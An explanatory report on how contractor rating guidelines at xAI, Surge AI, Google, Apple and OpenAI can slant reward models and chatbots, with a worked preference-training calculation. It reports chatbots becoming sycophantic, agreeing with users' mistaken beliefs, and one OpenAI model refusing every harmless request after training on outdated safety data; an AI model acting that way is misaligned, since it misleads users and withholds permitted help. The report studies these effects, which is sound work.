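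The training data changed too. In June 2025 Musk asked users of X for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on, and Czopek found falsehoods among the replies. Nobody outside xAI knows how much of this material it used. Grok 4 also sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a contested question. According to an AFP story carried by Space Daily, it did so when asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. An answer that agrees with Musk may therefore come from that search rather than from anything a tutor did.

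xAI's model card for Grok 4 lists human feedback as one part of the training, alongside rewards for verifiably correct answers and grading by other models. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which covers a later version, describes an AI judge that helped to penalise unwanted tendencies during training. Companies can give an AI judge the same guidelines as human raters, so the document might have influenced Grok through a judge as well. xAI has not disclosed whether any judge received it.

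xAI dismissed a number of tutors in the autumn of 2025, many of them generalists, and then recruited accountants, scientists and other specialists, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. It dismissed more tutors in March 2026. The newer tutors may have read a revised document or none of these examples, but earlier tutors' ratings could still be in the preference dataset.

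Even xAI's own scores can't be compared over time, so the apparent drop from Grok 4's 0.36 to Grok 4.5's 20.4% isn't evidence of improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports the newer figure as a rate of "epistemic bias", while the older one was an average on a three-point scale. The new measure also counts opinions that Grok expresses where it should stay neutral.

xAI could learn more from a small experiment with its tutors than from further tests of the chatbot. It could randomly give half of them the document without the border example and ask everyone to rate the Texas, gun-law and 2025 border answers. If the tutors who had seen the example marked down all three, they had probably taken it as a rule about including critics. If they marked down only the gun-law answer, they had taken it as a rule about Biden.

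## One immigration example in a dataset of ten thousand comparisons

Tests of Grok can't show how much xAI's border example affected its answers, because too much else changed at the same time. A calculation can show how large such an effect could be if raters followed the example. The starting numbers are all assumptions:

- A preference dataset contains 10,000 comparisons, of which 400 concern immigration.
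- In each of the 400, answer A stresses weak enforcement and answer B does not. The answers are equally good in other respects.
- Without a worked example on the subject, raters choose A half the time.
- With one worked example that favours an answer like A, they choose A 70% of the time.

A then wins about 280 of the 400 comparisons instead of 200, so the example has changed 80 labels, or 0.8% of the dataset.

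No experiment has measured a figure like the 70%. The 400, which is 4% of the comparisons, is probably too high for an ordinary dataset. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that 1.88% of the documents in one open preference dataset leaned left and 0.42% leaned right, so 4% on immigration alone would be unusual.

### From ratings to a reward gap

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, to turn choices into scores. Each answer has a score *r*, and the probability *P* that a rater prefers A to B is

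P = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability of preferring B has the same denominator, with exp(r(B)) on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of A, which are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Taking the natural logarithm gives the gap between the two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Without the example, the gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. With it, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. A reward model that fitted the 400 comparisons perfectly would therefore score answers like A 0.85 higher than answers like B. The perfect fit is another assumption, since a real reward model has to fit thousands of other comparisons with the same parameters. The gap depends on the percentage of raters who choose A, not the number of comparisons, although a model trained on only a few immigration comparisons may not learn it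 at all.

### From the reward gap to the chatbot

The next stage of training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores, but subtracts a penalty from the score for moving away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the chatbot could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

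Suppose the chatbot can give only answer A or answer B. The starting model gives A with probability *s* and the trained model gives it with probability *q*. Training then looks for the *q* that maximises

q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B) − β·[q·ln(q/s) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *q* is zero, which means that

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

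Since the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), this becomes

new odds of A = starting odds of A × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

The table shows results for a starting model that gives A and B equally often. Both values of β are assumptions. The middle rows show the results if the example has a weaker effect on raters.

| Raters who choose A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A (β = 1) | Chatbot gives A (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
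| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 98.6% |

When β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. When β is 0.2, the odds of A grow by a factor of about 69, and the chatbot almost always gives A even though three in ten raters didn't prefer it. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the trained model would give A 21% of the time with β at 1 and 88% with β at 0.2.

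A company can also use the reward model to choose among several answers. If half the answers resemble A, half resemble B, and the only difference in their scores is a higher reward for A, the best of four will resemble A 94% of the time, however small the gap, because an answer resembling B is chosen only when all four resemble B.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same chain from biased ratings to a biased chatbot, for the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of prompts containing such a belief, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with it than to answers that corrected it. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The direction of the reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, as it does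 in the calculation. But Shapira and colleagues note that their formulas assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and the figure of 98.6% depends on the same assumptions.

### More raters, same slant

A company can cancel out the slant from raters' personal opinions by using a large and varied group of raters. Assume that raters' personal leanings on enforcement average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the units of the reward gap. Without the example, a rater one standard deviation above the average would choose A 69% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below would choose it 31% of the time.

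The average leaning of *n* raters has a spread of 0.8/√n. For 50 raters that is 0.11, and for 5,000 it is 0.01. Now suppose that all of them have read the same worked example and that it adds 0.85 to each rater's leaning. The average of 50 shifts of 0.85 is 0.85, and so is the average of 5,000. Hiring more raters removes the personal opinions and leaves a more precise estimate of the shared slant. (Strictly, a reward model fits the raters' pooled choices and not their average log-odds. Raters with such different leanings would choose A about 68% of the time, which hardly affects the result.)

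Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about another shared influence, the stress of distressing or badly organised work. They point out that the bias can survive averaging even if raters don't influence one another, as long as some of the ratings shift in a consistent direction. If the shift affects a fifth of the ratings and moves each by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by three points however many ratings the company collects. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they have no measurements of stressed raters.

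In one experiment, more feedback from politically slanted groups of users widened the difference between two models. For *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same small model on choices by simulated users. Nine in ten users were Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. With 10 users per question, the copies chose different answers to 20.6% of new survey questions. With 50 users, they differed on 32.9%. The researchers ran each condition only once. The users' politics came from opinion surveys, not guidelines, but the training used no information about why most users leaned the same way.

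### Agreement rises as the slant enters

Companies often check quality by having two raters judge the same pair of answers. The raters agree if both choose A or both choose B. If each independently chooses A with probability *P*, they agree with probability *P*² + (1 − *P*)².

- Without the example: 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%
- With the example: 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

Agreement on immigration would rise by eight percentage points, but only because more raters favour answers that stress weak enforcement. Even though this is the only reason for the rise, the company could reasonably conclude that the example had made its raters more reliable.

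Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, may not reveal the problem either. If the company records only whether raters preferred the first or the second answer, and A appears equally often in both positions, chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises from 0 to 0.16. Only a company already looking for the slant would record whether raters chose the answer that stressed weak enforcement. Kappa would then stay at 0, because 58% is the agreement expected from two people who each choose A 70% of the time at random.

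An eight-point rise in agreement on 4% of the comparisons raises agreement across the whole dataset by only about 0.3 points, so the change would be easy to miss in an overall average.

### From immigration to abortion and guns

The reward model will also score answers about abortion and guns, partly using features it learned from the immigration ratings. Answers like A may share several features besides the mention of weak enforcement, and the 400 comparisons don't show which of these led to the extra votes.

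| Feature that the reward model learns to favour | Abortion answer that gains | Gun answer that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Says that border enforcement is weak | None | None |
| Wants stricter laws | One for tighter abortion limits | One for tighter gun control |
| Takes a conservative position | One for tighter abortion limits | One for looser gun control |
| Criticises the government | Depends on who governs | Depends on who governs |

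Raters face this problem when a worked example doesn't give the reason for its judgment. Even if every rater understood the example narrowly, the reward model could still learn something broader from their choices.

If 0.5 of the 0.85 gap in the reward model's scores comes from the mention of border enforcement and 0.35 from taking a conservative position, then on a gun prompt an answer against new controls would score 0.35 more than an equally good answer in favour. A chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the one against new controls 59% of the time with β at 1 and 85% with β at 0.2.

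The other 9,600 comparisons limit this spread. If enough of them concern guns and raters split evenly between the two sides, the reward model can learn not to score conservative positions higher on that topic. The slant is more likely to spread to topics with few comparisons.

Researchers have seen political training spread in this way, though not from a worked example. Törnberg and colleagues removed one broad area, such as culture, identity and immigration, from the training questions and then tested the paired models on it. Two copies of a small Qwen model still differed on about 40% of the questions in the missing areas, and on average their answers matched the positions of the simulated users' parties. Other models gave less consistent results. Mistral showed a consistent partisan difference mainly on economic policy and welfare, and the direction for GPT-OSS changed with the topic and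 the wording of the prompt. The figures are a poor guide to the effect of one example, because the mix of users was deliberately extreme and the models learned directly from the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the full path from ratings to reward model to chatbot in *From Constitutions to Control*, although they studied gender bias. They altered the labels in a set of job recommendations so that more of the preferred answers matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it to the language models trained with them. After this training, GPT-OSS also recommended films according to gender stereotypes, even though the altered labels concerned only jobs.

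The same researchers built another kind of reward model that scores named features separately, including liberal and conservative argument. When they raised the reward for conservative argument and lowered it for liberal argument, the trained models became more conservative even on political topics they hadn't been trained on. This supports the second half of the reasoning about guns, that a general political feature in the reward affects many topics, but it doesn't show that ratings on immigration alone would create such a feature.

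Training a language model to lean left or right on one political topic can shift its stance on others, and research suggests this is because the topics share neurons, the model's internal units. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained models to lean left or right on one of six topics and looked for neurons whose activity changed. About 4.35% of the neurons changed whichever topic they used, while about 0.65% were specific to one topic. In a Llama model trained to lean right on immigration, freezing the general neurons during training cut a measure of the spread to other topics from 0.68 to 0.48. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may have similar neurons, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any.

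Training data that doesn't look political can still change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to support coastal or southern American sports teams changed its answers to some political questions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) likewise found ideological shifts after training on narrow, apparently harmless data.

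Reward models can also give a feature more weight than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features such as flattery and found an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A reward model might similarly favour answers that sound like complaints about weak enforcement, whatever their subject.

### Political bias in existing reward models

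Reward models differ in their values, often for reasons unrelated to the ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. In an earlier study, two of these reward models had scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

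Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed, but largely disappeared only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the values a reward model inherits from its base model could therefore outweigh anything it learns from 400 ratings on immigration.

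*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models differed in how well they matched public opinion overall, but ranking social groups by how closely each model matched them tended to give a similar order. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education. One company's guidelines can't easily explain a ranking shared by models from several developers, though the developers may have used similar data.

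An older paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found that three open reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. This result is compatible with Elle's, despite the apparent conflict, because Elle compared survey answers across social groups, whose members hold a mixture of views, while Fulay and colleagues compared pairs of openly partisan statements. The lean was strong on climate change but reversed on taxes, so a reward model's average lean does little to predict how it will score an answer on immigration.

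Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the political statements they found. The models still favoured the left in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers could not fully explain this, but it shows that a political slant can appear without political ratings or a political example in the guidelines.

This research shows that reward models can carry political and other value biases, and that bias in labels can pass through them, which makes the calculation plausible. But none of it varied the raters' guidelines, so it can't show that a particular example caused a particular slant. To test that, researchers would need two groups of raters to rate the same answers, with the example in only one group's guidelines, and then train a reward model on each group's ratings from the same starting model.

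### When the effect fades

The effect would disappear most simply if raters ignored the example. If only one rating in ten follows it, A's share rises from 50% to 52%. With β at 1 the chatbot hardly changes, but with β at 0.2 it gives A 60% of the time. A could also lose votes if the example made other answers look mild by contrast.

The example also has less effect when the answers differ mainly in quality. Suppose B is so much more accurate that raters would choose A only 10% of the time without the example. If the example multiplies the odds by the same factor as before, A's share rises to only 21%. A low β then favors the better answer. With β at 0.2 and even starting odds, the chatbot gives A only about 0.1% of the time. The example matters most when raters have no strong reason to prefer either answer, which is often the case on contested questions.

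A second example that reduced the log-odds of A by 0.85 would cancel the first if raters applied both equally to the same prompts. Two examples that look balanced might not cancel out if one is more memorable or gives a clearer reason. Törnberg and colleagues achieved a similar balance by mixing the feedback from their Democratic and Republican users. When both models learned from the general population, they differed on 3.8% of new questions, compared with 31.9% when each learned only from its own users.

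New ratings can also dilute the old ones. If the company removes the example and collects another 400 comparisons on immigration, with raters now evenly split, A's share of the combined data is still 60%. Lowering it to 52% would take 3,600 new comparisons instead of 400. Deleting the old comparisons would be cheaper, if the company can identify them.

Other stages of training may matter more than any of these ratings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through training and recorded whether their answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion. The models mostly acquired their positions when they learned to imitate sample answers. Later training on two standard preference datasets changed these positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style and length but seldom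 in political stance.

Bhatia and colleagues also built a preference dataset in which the answers did take opposite sides and the preferred answer always came from the same side. It had 9,453 prompts, close to the 10,000 comparisons assumed here. Training directly on the pairs moved a Llama model strongly when the preferred side matched its existing stance on immigration, but only part of the way when it didn't. Training with a reward model and a penalty, the method used for InstructGPT, barely changed the model's stance. A smaller β allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts.

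This is strong evidence against treating 98.6% as a forecast. Every label in that dataset favoured one side, which is a much stronger signal than a 70–30 split on 4% of the comparisons. Even so, the usual method had little effect at its normal settings. A worked example could have more influence at the earlier stage if the people who write the sample answers read the same guidelines.

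## Contractor guidelines on guns, preaching and diversity

The calculation about immigration assumed a single example that favoured one side. Journalists have obtained guidelines from several other companies, and these also contain pairs of examples, lists of phrases to avoid and lists of sensitive topics. Each affects ratings of contested answers differently.

### Two prompts on either side of a line

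Surge AI hires contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech to produce and rate training data for chatbot developers such as Google and OpenAI. It left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge last updated the document on 16 July 2024 and took it offline when the magazine contacted the company. A spokesperson said that the document was "several years old", that Surge had used it only for internal research, and that the examples were deliberately provocative. But the last update was only a year old, and the introduction is addressed to people who mark answers as unsafe.

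Nobody outside Surge knows which chatbots the document affected, if any. It may not reflect any developer's wishes, because vendors sometimes write guidance themselves. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s* describes a Surge spreadsheet of approved and banned sources for work on Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic said Surge had made the spreadsheet without Anthropic's involvement.

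Under Surge's guidance, a chatbot must not give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun. It may explain how guns are manufactured, describe their types and specifications, and compare weapons.

If the document contained only the refusal, a rater could reasonably conclude that chatbots should avoid the whole subject of guns. The permitted example paired with it rules out that reading. A second example of a refusal, such as refusing to help convert a rifle to automatic fire, would have taken up as much space and made the misreading more likely.

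The pair still leaves some doubt because the two examples differ in both the kind of answer and the kind of gun. One concerns instructions for printing guns, and the other concerns general information about guns of any kind. Suppose a chatbot gives steps for milling a rifle part in a home workshop. The answer is unsafe if the fault was giving instructions, but acceptable if the fault was discussing printed guns. A short summary of how people print guns would be acceptable under the first reading and unsafe under the second.

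Another pair differs by little more than a word. The chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?", but if the user asks how people break into office buildings, it can give a general explanation that mentions avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances. The document also has a general rule that a chatbot may describe illegal acts "at a high level". Together, the rule and the two pairs suggest that a rater should consider both how usable the details are and what the user seems to want. A rater who judged only by grammar would allow "how do people print a gun, step by step?", and the word "I" is weak evidence of what a user wants. Thomas le Bonniec, who researches AI labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that workers have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous.

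The rules also forbid encouraging illegal behaviour, and Futurism points out that "illegal" is vague when laws differ between countries. US federal law generally allows people to make a gun at home for their own use, so a rater there couldn't have derived the ban on instructions for printing a gun from the word "illegal". The example therefore adds to the rule, as Macaulay's illustrations did.

Neither example in the gun pair addresses whether a state should ban semi-automatic rifles. Arguments for and against a ban both pass because they contain no instructions. This is a strength of the pair, since it limits dangerous help without taking a side on gun policy. It could slightly affect the debate over how strictly to regulate untraceable home-made guns. That depends partly on how easy they are to make, and raters who fear that any detail is unsafe may favour vague answers on that point.

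### Gay jokes and AI takeover

In one of Surge's pairs, the chatbot should turn down a request for an essay claiming that all gay people want to impose a "gay agenda", but may answer "what's a good joke about gay people?" The document allows the joke because the user may want inoffensive humour. The joke must not insult gay people or put them at risk of harm, and the document notes that they have a "protected characteristic".

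A rater could think the essay is unacceptable because it makes a hostile generalisation about a protected group, or because it attacks the gay rights movement. If the generalisation is the problem, the chatbot should also refuse to write an essay claiming that all Christians want to push their religion on everyone, but it may write one against same-sex marriage. If the attack on the movement is the problem, it may write the essay about Christians but should refuse the one against same-sex marriage. The reason given for rejecting the joke supports the first reading, because it concerns harm to people rather than their political aims. This pair therefore gives raters more guidance than the gun pair does, although they have to apply the reason given for the joke to the essay.

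Surge also told workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety, rather than as a "dangerous content violation". Inc. took this to mean that superintelligent AI was no cause for concern, and le Bonniec saw a "techno-solutionist" outlook in it. Both readings go further than the instruction, which only tells workers how to classify a claim. A company could think an AI takeover likely and still decide that a chatbot does no harm by discussing one. But raters can infer an opinion about AI from the instruction, just as a journalist and a researcher did.

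The document's introduction gives some guidance on how broadly to apply its examples. It says that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before, and that workers who mark answers as unsafe when they personally think them fine may be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". This discourages raters from penalising everything that resembles a refused example, but it also makes the result depend on their opinions. Raters will disagree about whether an essay against same-sex marriage is fine, and the introduction encourages each to trust their own judgment.

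### Whether preaching is only a matter of tone

The invented gun page called its bad answer "preachy", and real guidelines use the same word. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025) described leaked instructions for freelancers who worked on Google and Meta projects through Alignerr and Outlier, Scale AI's platform. The freelancers had to flag preachy answers and sometimes rewrite them. The reporters found rules against a preachy tone in five sets of project documents. "Preach" appeared 123 times in the set for Mint, a Google project. Meta declined to comment, and Google, Scale AI and Alignerr did not respond.

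Under Mint's definition, an answer is preachy if it urges users to change their point of view, assumes they mean harm, judges them, or promotes "an unsolicited opinion". The project also listed suspect phrases, including "It is important to remember…" and "I urge you to…", and objected to long explanations of why the chatbot won't answer.

This definition would partly settle the puzzle on the gun page. The closing plea about bereaved families probably counts as urging. The one-sided comparison between countries probably doesn't count as preaching, because the user invited an opinion by asking whether the state should ban the rifles. But if the user had first said that a ban would be wrong, the same comparison would be an attempt to change the user's point of view, while an answer that agreed with the user would not. Applied literally, the rule protects whatever opinion the user already holds,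 which has nothing to do with tone.

This difficulty doesn't arise in Mint's own sample. The user asks whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich, and the chatbot's flagged reply is that the comparison is not appropriate. It could instead say that homelessness is far worse, a clear moral judgement that answers the question without scolding anyone. Almost everyone agrees with that judgement, so nothing is lost by leaving out the reproach.

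On contested questions, a caveat may contain the point in dispute. If a user asks for the nearest abortion clinic, a chatbot might give the address and add, "It is important to remember that this ends a human life." Most raters would call that preachy, but without it the answer treats abortion as ordinary medical care, which its opponents say it is not. If a user asks which pistol to keep by the bed, the chatbot might add, "It is important to remember that a gun at home raises the risk of suicide." Without that caveat, the answer treats the pistol like any other purchase.

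Removing both caveats is fair to left and right, and there is a good case for it. Neither user asked for moral advice, and a company has no obvious right to give it to millions of people. But by removing them, the company makes a substantive judgment that these choices are the user's own business.

A rater can separate a preachy tone from the content by deleting the words "It is important to remember that" and keeping the claim. If the sentence about suicide still seems to deserve a low mark, the rater was objecting to the claim rather than its tone. Raters can make that edit when they rewrite answers, but often can't when they compare finished ones. If one answer is preachy and the other has no warning, they will choose the one without the warning, and the reward model may learn to penalise warnings as well as preaching.

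Experimental evidence suggests that content matters more to users than tone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 804 people read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then saw an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. People who saw the supportive reply rated the person's behaviour about two points more favourably on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot, and the difference was about one point. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) that they had also tried a more neutral delivery with the same content, and that "it made no difference".

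People in both experiments rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality, so raters who follow their own preferences may mark down criticism even without a rule against preaching. But the experiments concerned private quarrels, and the critical replies disagreed with people outright, which goes further than adding a caveat. The experiments don't show that Mint's rule made any chatbot more flattering.

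Cheng and colleagues also note that a reply can support a user by leaving something out. If someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the chatbot offers only practical suggestions, it may seem to accept X. Offering only suggestions may be the best available choice on a contested question, since the alternative is to argue with users who only wanted help, but it is harder to defend when the user is about to hurt someone.

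Companies can write rules that separate tone from content. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system in which a language model checks answers for separate features, including disclaimers and "judgmental" language such as "That request is reprehensible". For some requests about self-harm, a disclaimer counts in an answer's favour, while judgmental language makes the answer unacceptable. A rater who scored the two separately could mark down an answer about guns for scolding and still give it credit for a disclaimer.

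A rule against preaching can also keep users from learning why a chatbot refused a request. Business Insider reported that, as of May 2025, Anthropic's system prompt instructed Claude not to explain refusals because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". If a chatbot refuses a request for a speech against immigration and doesn't explain why, the user can't tell whether it refused because of the politics, a false claim or an insult.

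### Apple's lists of sensitive topics

In September 2025 Politico reported on guidelines for people who rate Apple's AI models. About 200 of them worked in Barcelona for TransPerfect, a translation and data company. Politico had seen a version used from 2024 to early 2025 and another that Apple issued in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises the differences. The March version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights.

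Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said that it updates its topics regularly. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims completely false and said that the company had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which had changed any policy. Neither denied that the wording had changed. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, considered the edits routine maintenance and found no sign that Apple had adopted Trump's views. Mentions of Trump had risen from three to 11, but that count is hard to interpret without the surrounding sentences. Politico itself found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

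Most of these changes affect categories rather than worked examples. Raters can see which answers a category covers but not how to judge them, whereas a worked example shows how one answer was judged, leaving them to guess which others it applies to. According to AppleInsider, raters must pay closer attention to controversial topics, and answers on them need more consideration, context and evidence.

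A category can still change ratings. Suppose a chatbot says that companies should keep their diversity programmes because opposing them is intolerant. MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* quotes the 2024 definition of intolerance, which included "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". A rater could have cited that definition in the answer's favour. The March 2025 guidelines no longer included it and classed the topic as controversial, so the same rater would have had reason to expect the answer to cover the other side.

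The label is more ambiguous for vaccines. It might lead a rater to check the medical evidence more carefully, or to expect two sides on a question that the evidence has settled. A worked example could show raters which of these Apple wanted.

Both versions included a real example, the prompt "Hey, can you tell me why Trump supporters are so radical?" The 2024 guidelines called it potentially "an example of discrimination based on political affiliation". The 2025 guidelines told raters to scrutinise the word "radical", which might seem "inflammatory or judgmental", and added that applying it to a whole group could be stereotyping. Raters were to treat the prompt as a problem under both versions, but the change of reason affects which other prompts the example covers.

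| New prompt | Reason given in 2024 | Reason given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why are Democrats so radical? | Covered | Covered |
| Should firms avoid hiring Trump supporters? | Covered | Not covered |
| Why are vegans so radical? | Not covered | Covered |

AppleInsider described the change as an escalation from discriminatory to inflammatory. It could equally be a softening, since the guidelines still classed discrimination as harmful, while a word that "may be perceived" as inflammatory might be acceptable. Raters also had to decide whether the example protected every political group or showed a special concern for Trump's supporters, which they couldn't tell from the prompt alone.

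### Ratings that outlast the guidelines

A change to the guidelines leaves past ratings as they were, unlike a court's decision to overrule a precedent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that training on human preferences uses a snapshot from when a company collected them. If Apple used its contractors' ratings for training, a 2024 comparison that favoured the answer about intolerance would still reward such answers after March 2025. Apple said only that vendors help evaluate its models, and ratings used purely for evaluation would not cause this problem.

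Outdated ratings can be hard to find, as the Trump example shows. Its prompt is a problem under both versions of the guidelines, though for different reasons, so a search for that example would turn up nothing wrong. The ratings that need rechecking are about hiring and vegans. Frequent updates make the search harder. If all 70 of TransPerfect's updates applied to one project, a new version arrived about every five days, and a year's ratings would be hard to separate by version unless someone recorded which one each rater had used.

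Surge's guidance was also a revision, and it loosened earlier rules. If a rater had marked a description of gun manufacturing as unsafe under the stricter rules, the new document would have contradicted that label. When Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on similarly outdated safety data, the resulting chatbot often refused harmless requests. Adding automatically checked rules to the reward reduced these refusals by 10%, and no one had to rate the old answers again.

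In the statements that 9to5Mac quotes, neither Apple nor TransPerfect mentions what happened to ratings made under the 2024 version. Mu and colleagues come closer to a company report of relabelling. They write that fixing such problems often requires new labels or new data, which is slow and expensive. In one case, a model trained on fresh human ratings refused every harmless request in their test. The instructions asked raters to collect varied answers but did not specify how often these should include a bad refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests came with one, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers fixed this by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

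The faulty safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, so a small share of the ratings can have a large effect, at least when it concerns something as distinctive as a refusal. The training set contained plenty of cases where refusing was right and too few where it was wrong. Unpaired examples in guidelines create a similar problem, as when a rater reads only the refused half of Surge's gun pair. But the repair corrected an imbalance in the data, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI revisits old ratings whenever a policy changes.

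*The Realignment Problem* lists several problems with rating everything again, including ambiguous new guidelines, raters whose interpretation drifts, and lower consistency at scale. It proposes TRACE, a method that compares existing preference data with the new policy and reverses or discards labels that conflict with it. On contested questions, reversing a label can reward the opposite slant. If a rater in 2024 preferred a one-sided answer for diversity programmes to a one-sided answer against them, and the new guidelines require context on both sides, the company should discard the comparison or add a better answer.

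Giving the finished model the new policy in its system prompt would be cheaper, but earlier training can keep the model from following it. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), three researchers at eBay, tested this with two small open models that decided whether to remove or allow posts. They first recorded each model's decisions without a policy, then gave it one that conflicted with some of them. When the policy was more permissive than the original decisions, the models kept between 20% and 49% of the decisions they should have changed. When it was stricter, they kept between 33% and 90%. The highest figure came from a Llama model that continued to allow medical claims it had been told to remove.

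After further training on examples of the new policy, the models changed fewer of the conflicting decisions in six of eight tests than they had with the prompt alone, although in three of those six the researchers had too few suitable examples. Barreto and colleagues could not trace the resistance to particular old labels. But larger models may follow new instructions better, and Grok's political answers shifted when xAI changed its system prompt.

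## OpenAI's examples, from fossil fuels in 2022 to party allegiance in 2026

Journalists revealed the guidelines for Grok's tutors, Google's Mint project and Apple's raters, but OpenAI has published some of its own. In February 2023 it released part of its instructions for ChatGPT's reviewers, its term for raters, including a worked example about fossil fuels. It later began publishing the Model Spec, a much longer rulebook, and in 2026 it explained how it chooses the rulebook's examples.

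### An argument "without qualifiers"

One section of the reviewer guidelines covers "culture war" topics, naming abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights (Kopytoff, 2023, *‘I can’t answer that’*). The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice. If a user asks about a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the views of some people and movements. If a user asks it to "write an argument for X", it should generally comply, unless the request is "inflammatory or dangerous". In the worked example, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the chatbot should provide it "without qualifiers".

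The rule requires the chatbot to comply but doesn't mention caveats, which the example forbids. The example also narrows the exception for anything "inflammatory or dangerous", which the guidelines define as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. A reviewer who blames fossil fuels for deaths from climate change could have put them in that category, but the example rules this out.

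The example's implications for other topics are less clear. A reviewer who considers abortion to be killing might think that an argument for abortion rights promotes something that led to massive loss of life. Another reviewer might think the same of an argument for looser gun laws. The fossil-fuel example counts against both, because it shows that OpenAI didn't want reviewers to apply the exception to everything they blame for deaths. But either reviewer could reply that their case is different because deaths from climate change are indirect. The list of "culture war" topics gives a firmer answer on abortion than the example does, but guns are not among the topics that Kopytoff mentions.

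"Without qualifiers" also applies only to requests for an argument. If a user asks whether the country should burn more coal, the chatbot should describe several views because the topic is controversial. A sentence about climate change is therefore a fault in a requested argument but part of a good answer to the coal question. A hurried reviewer who remembers only the phrase "without qualifiers" could mark down both responses.

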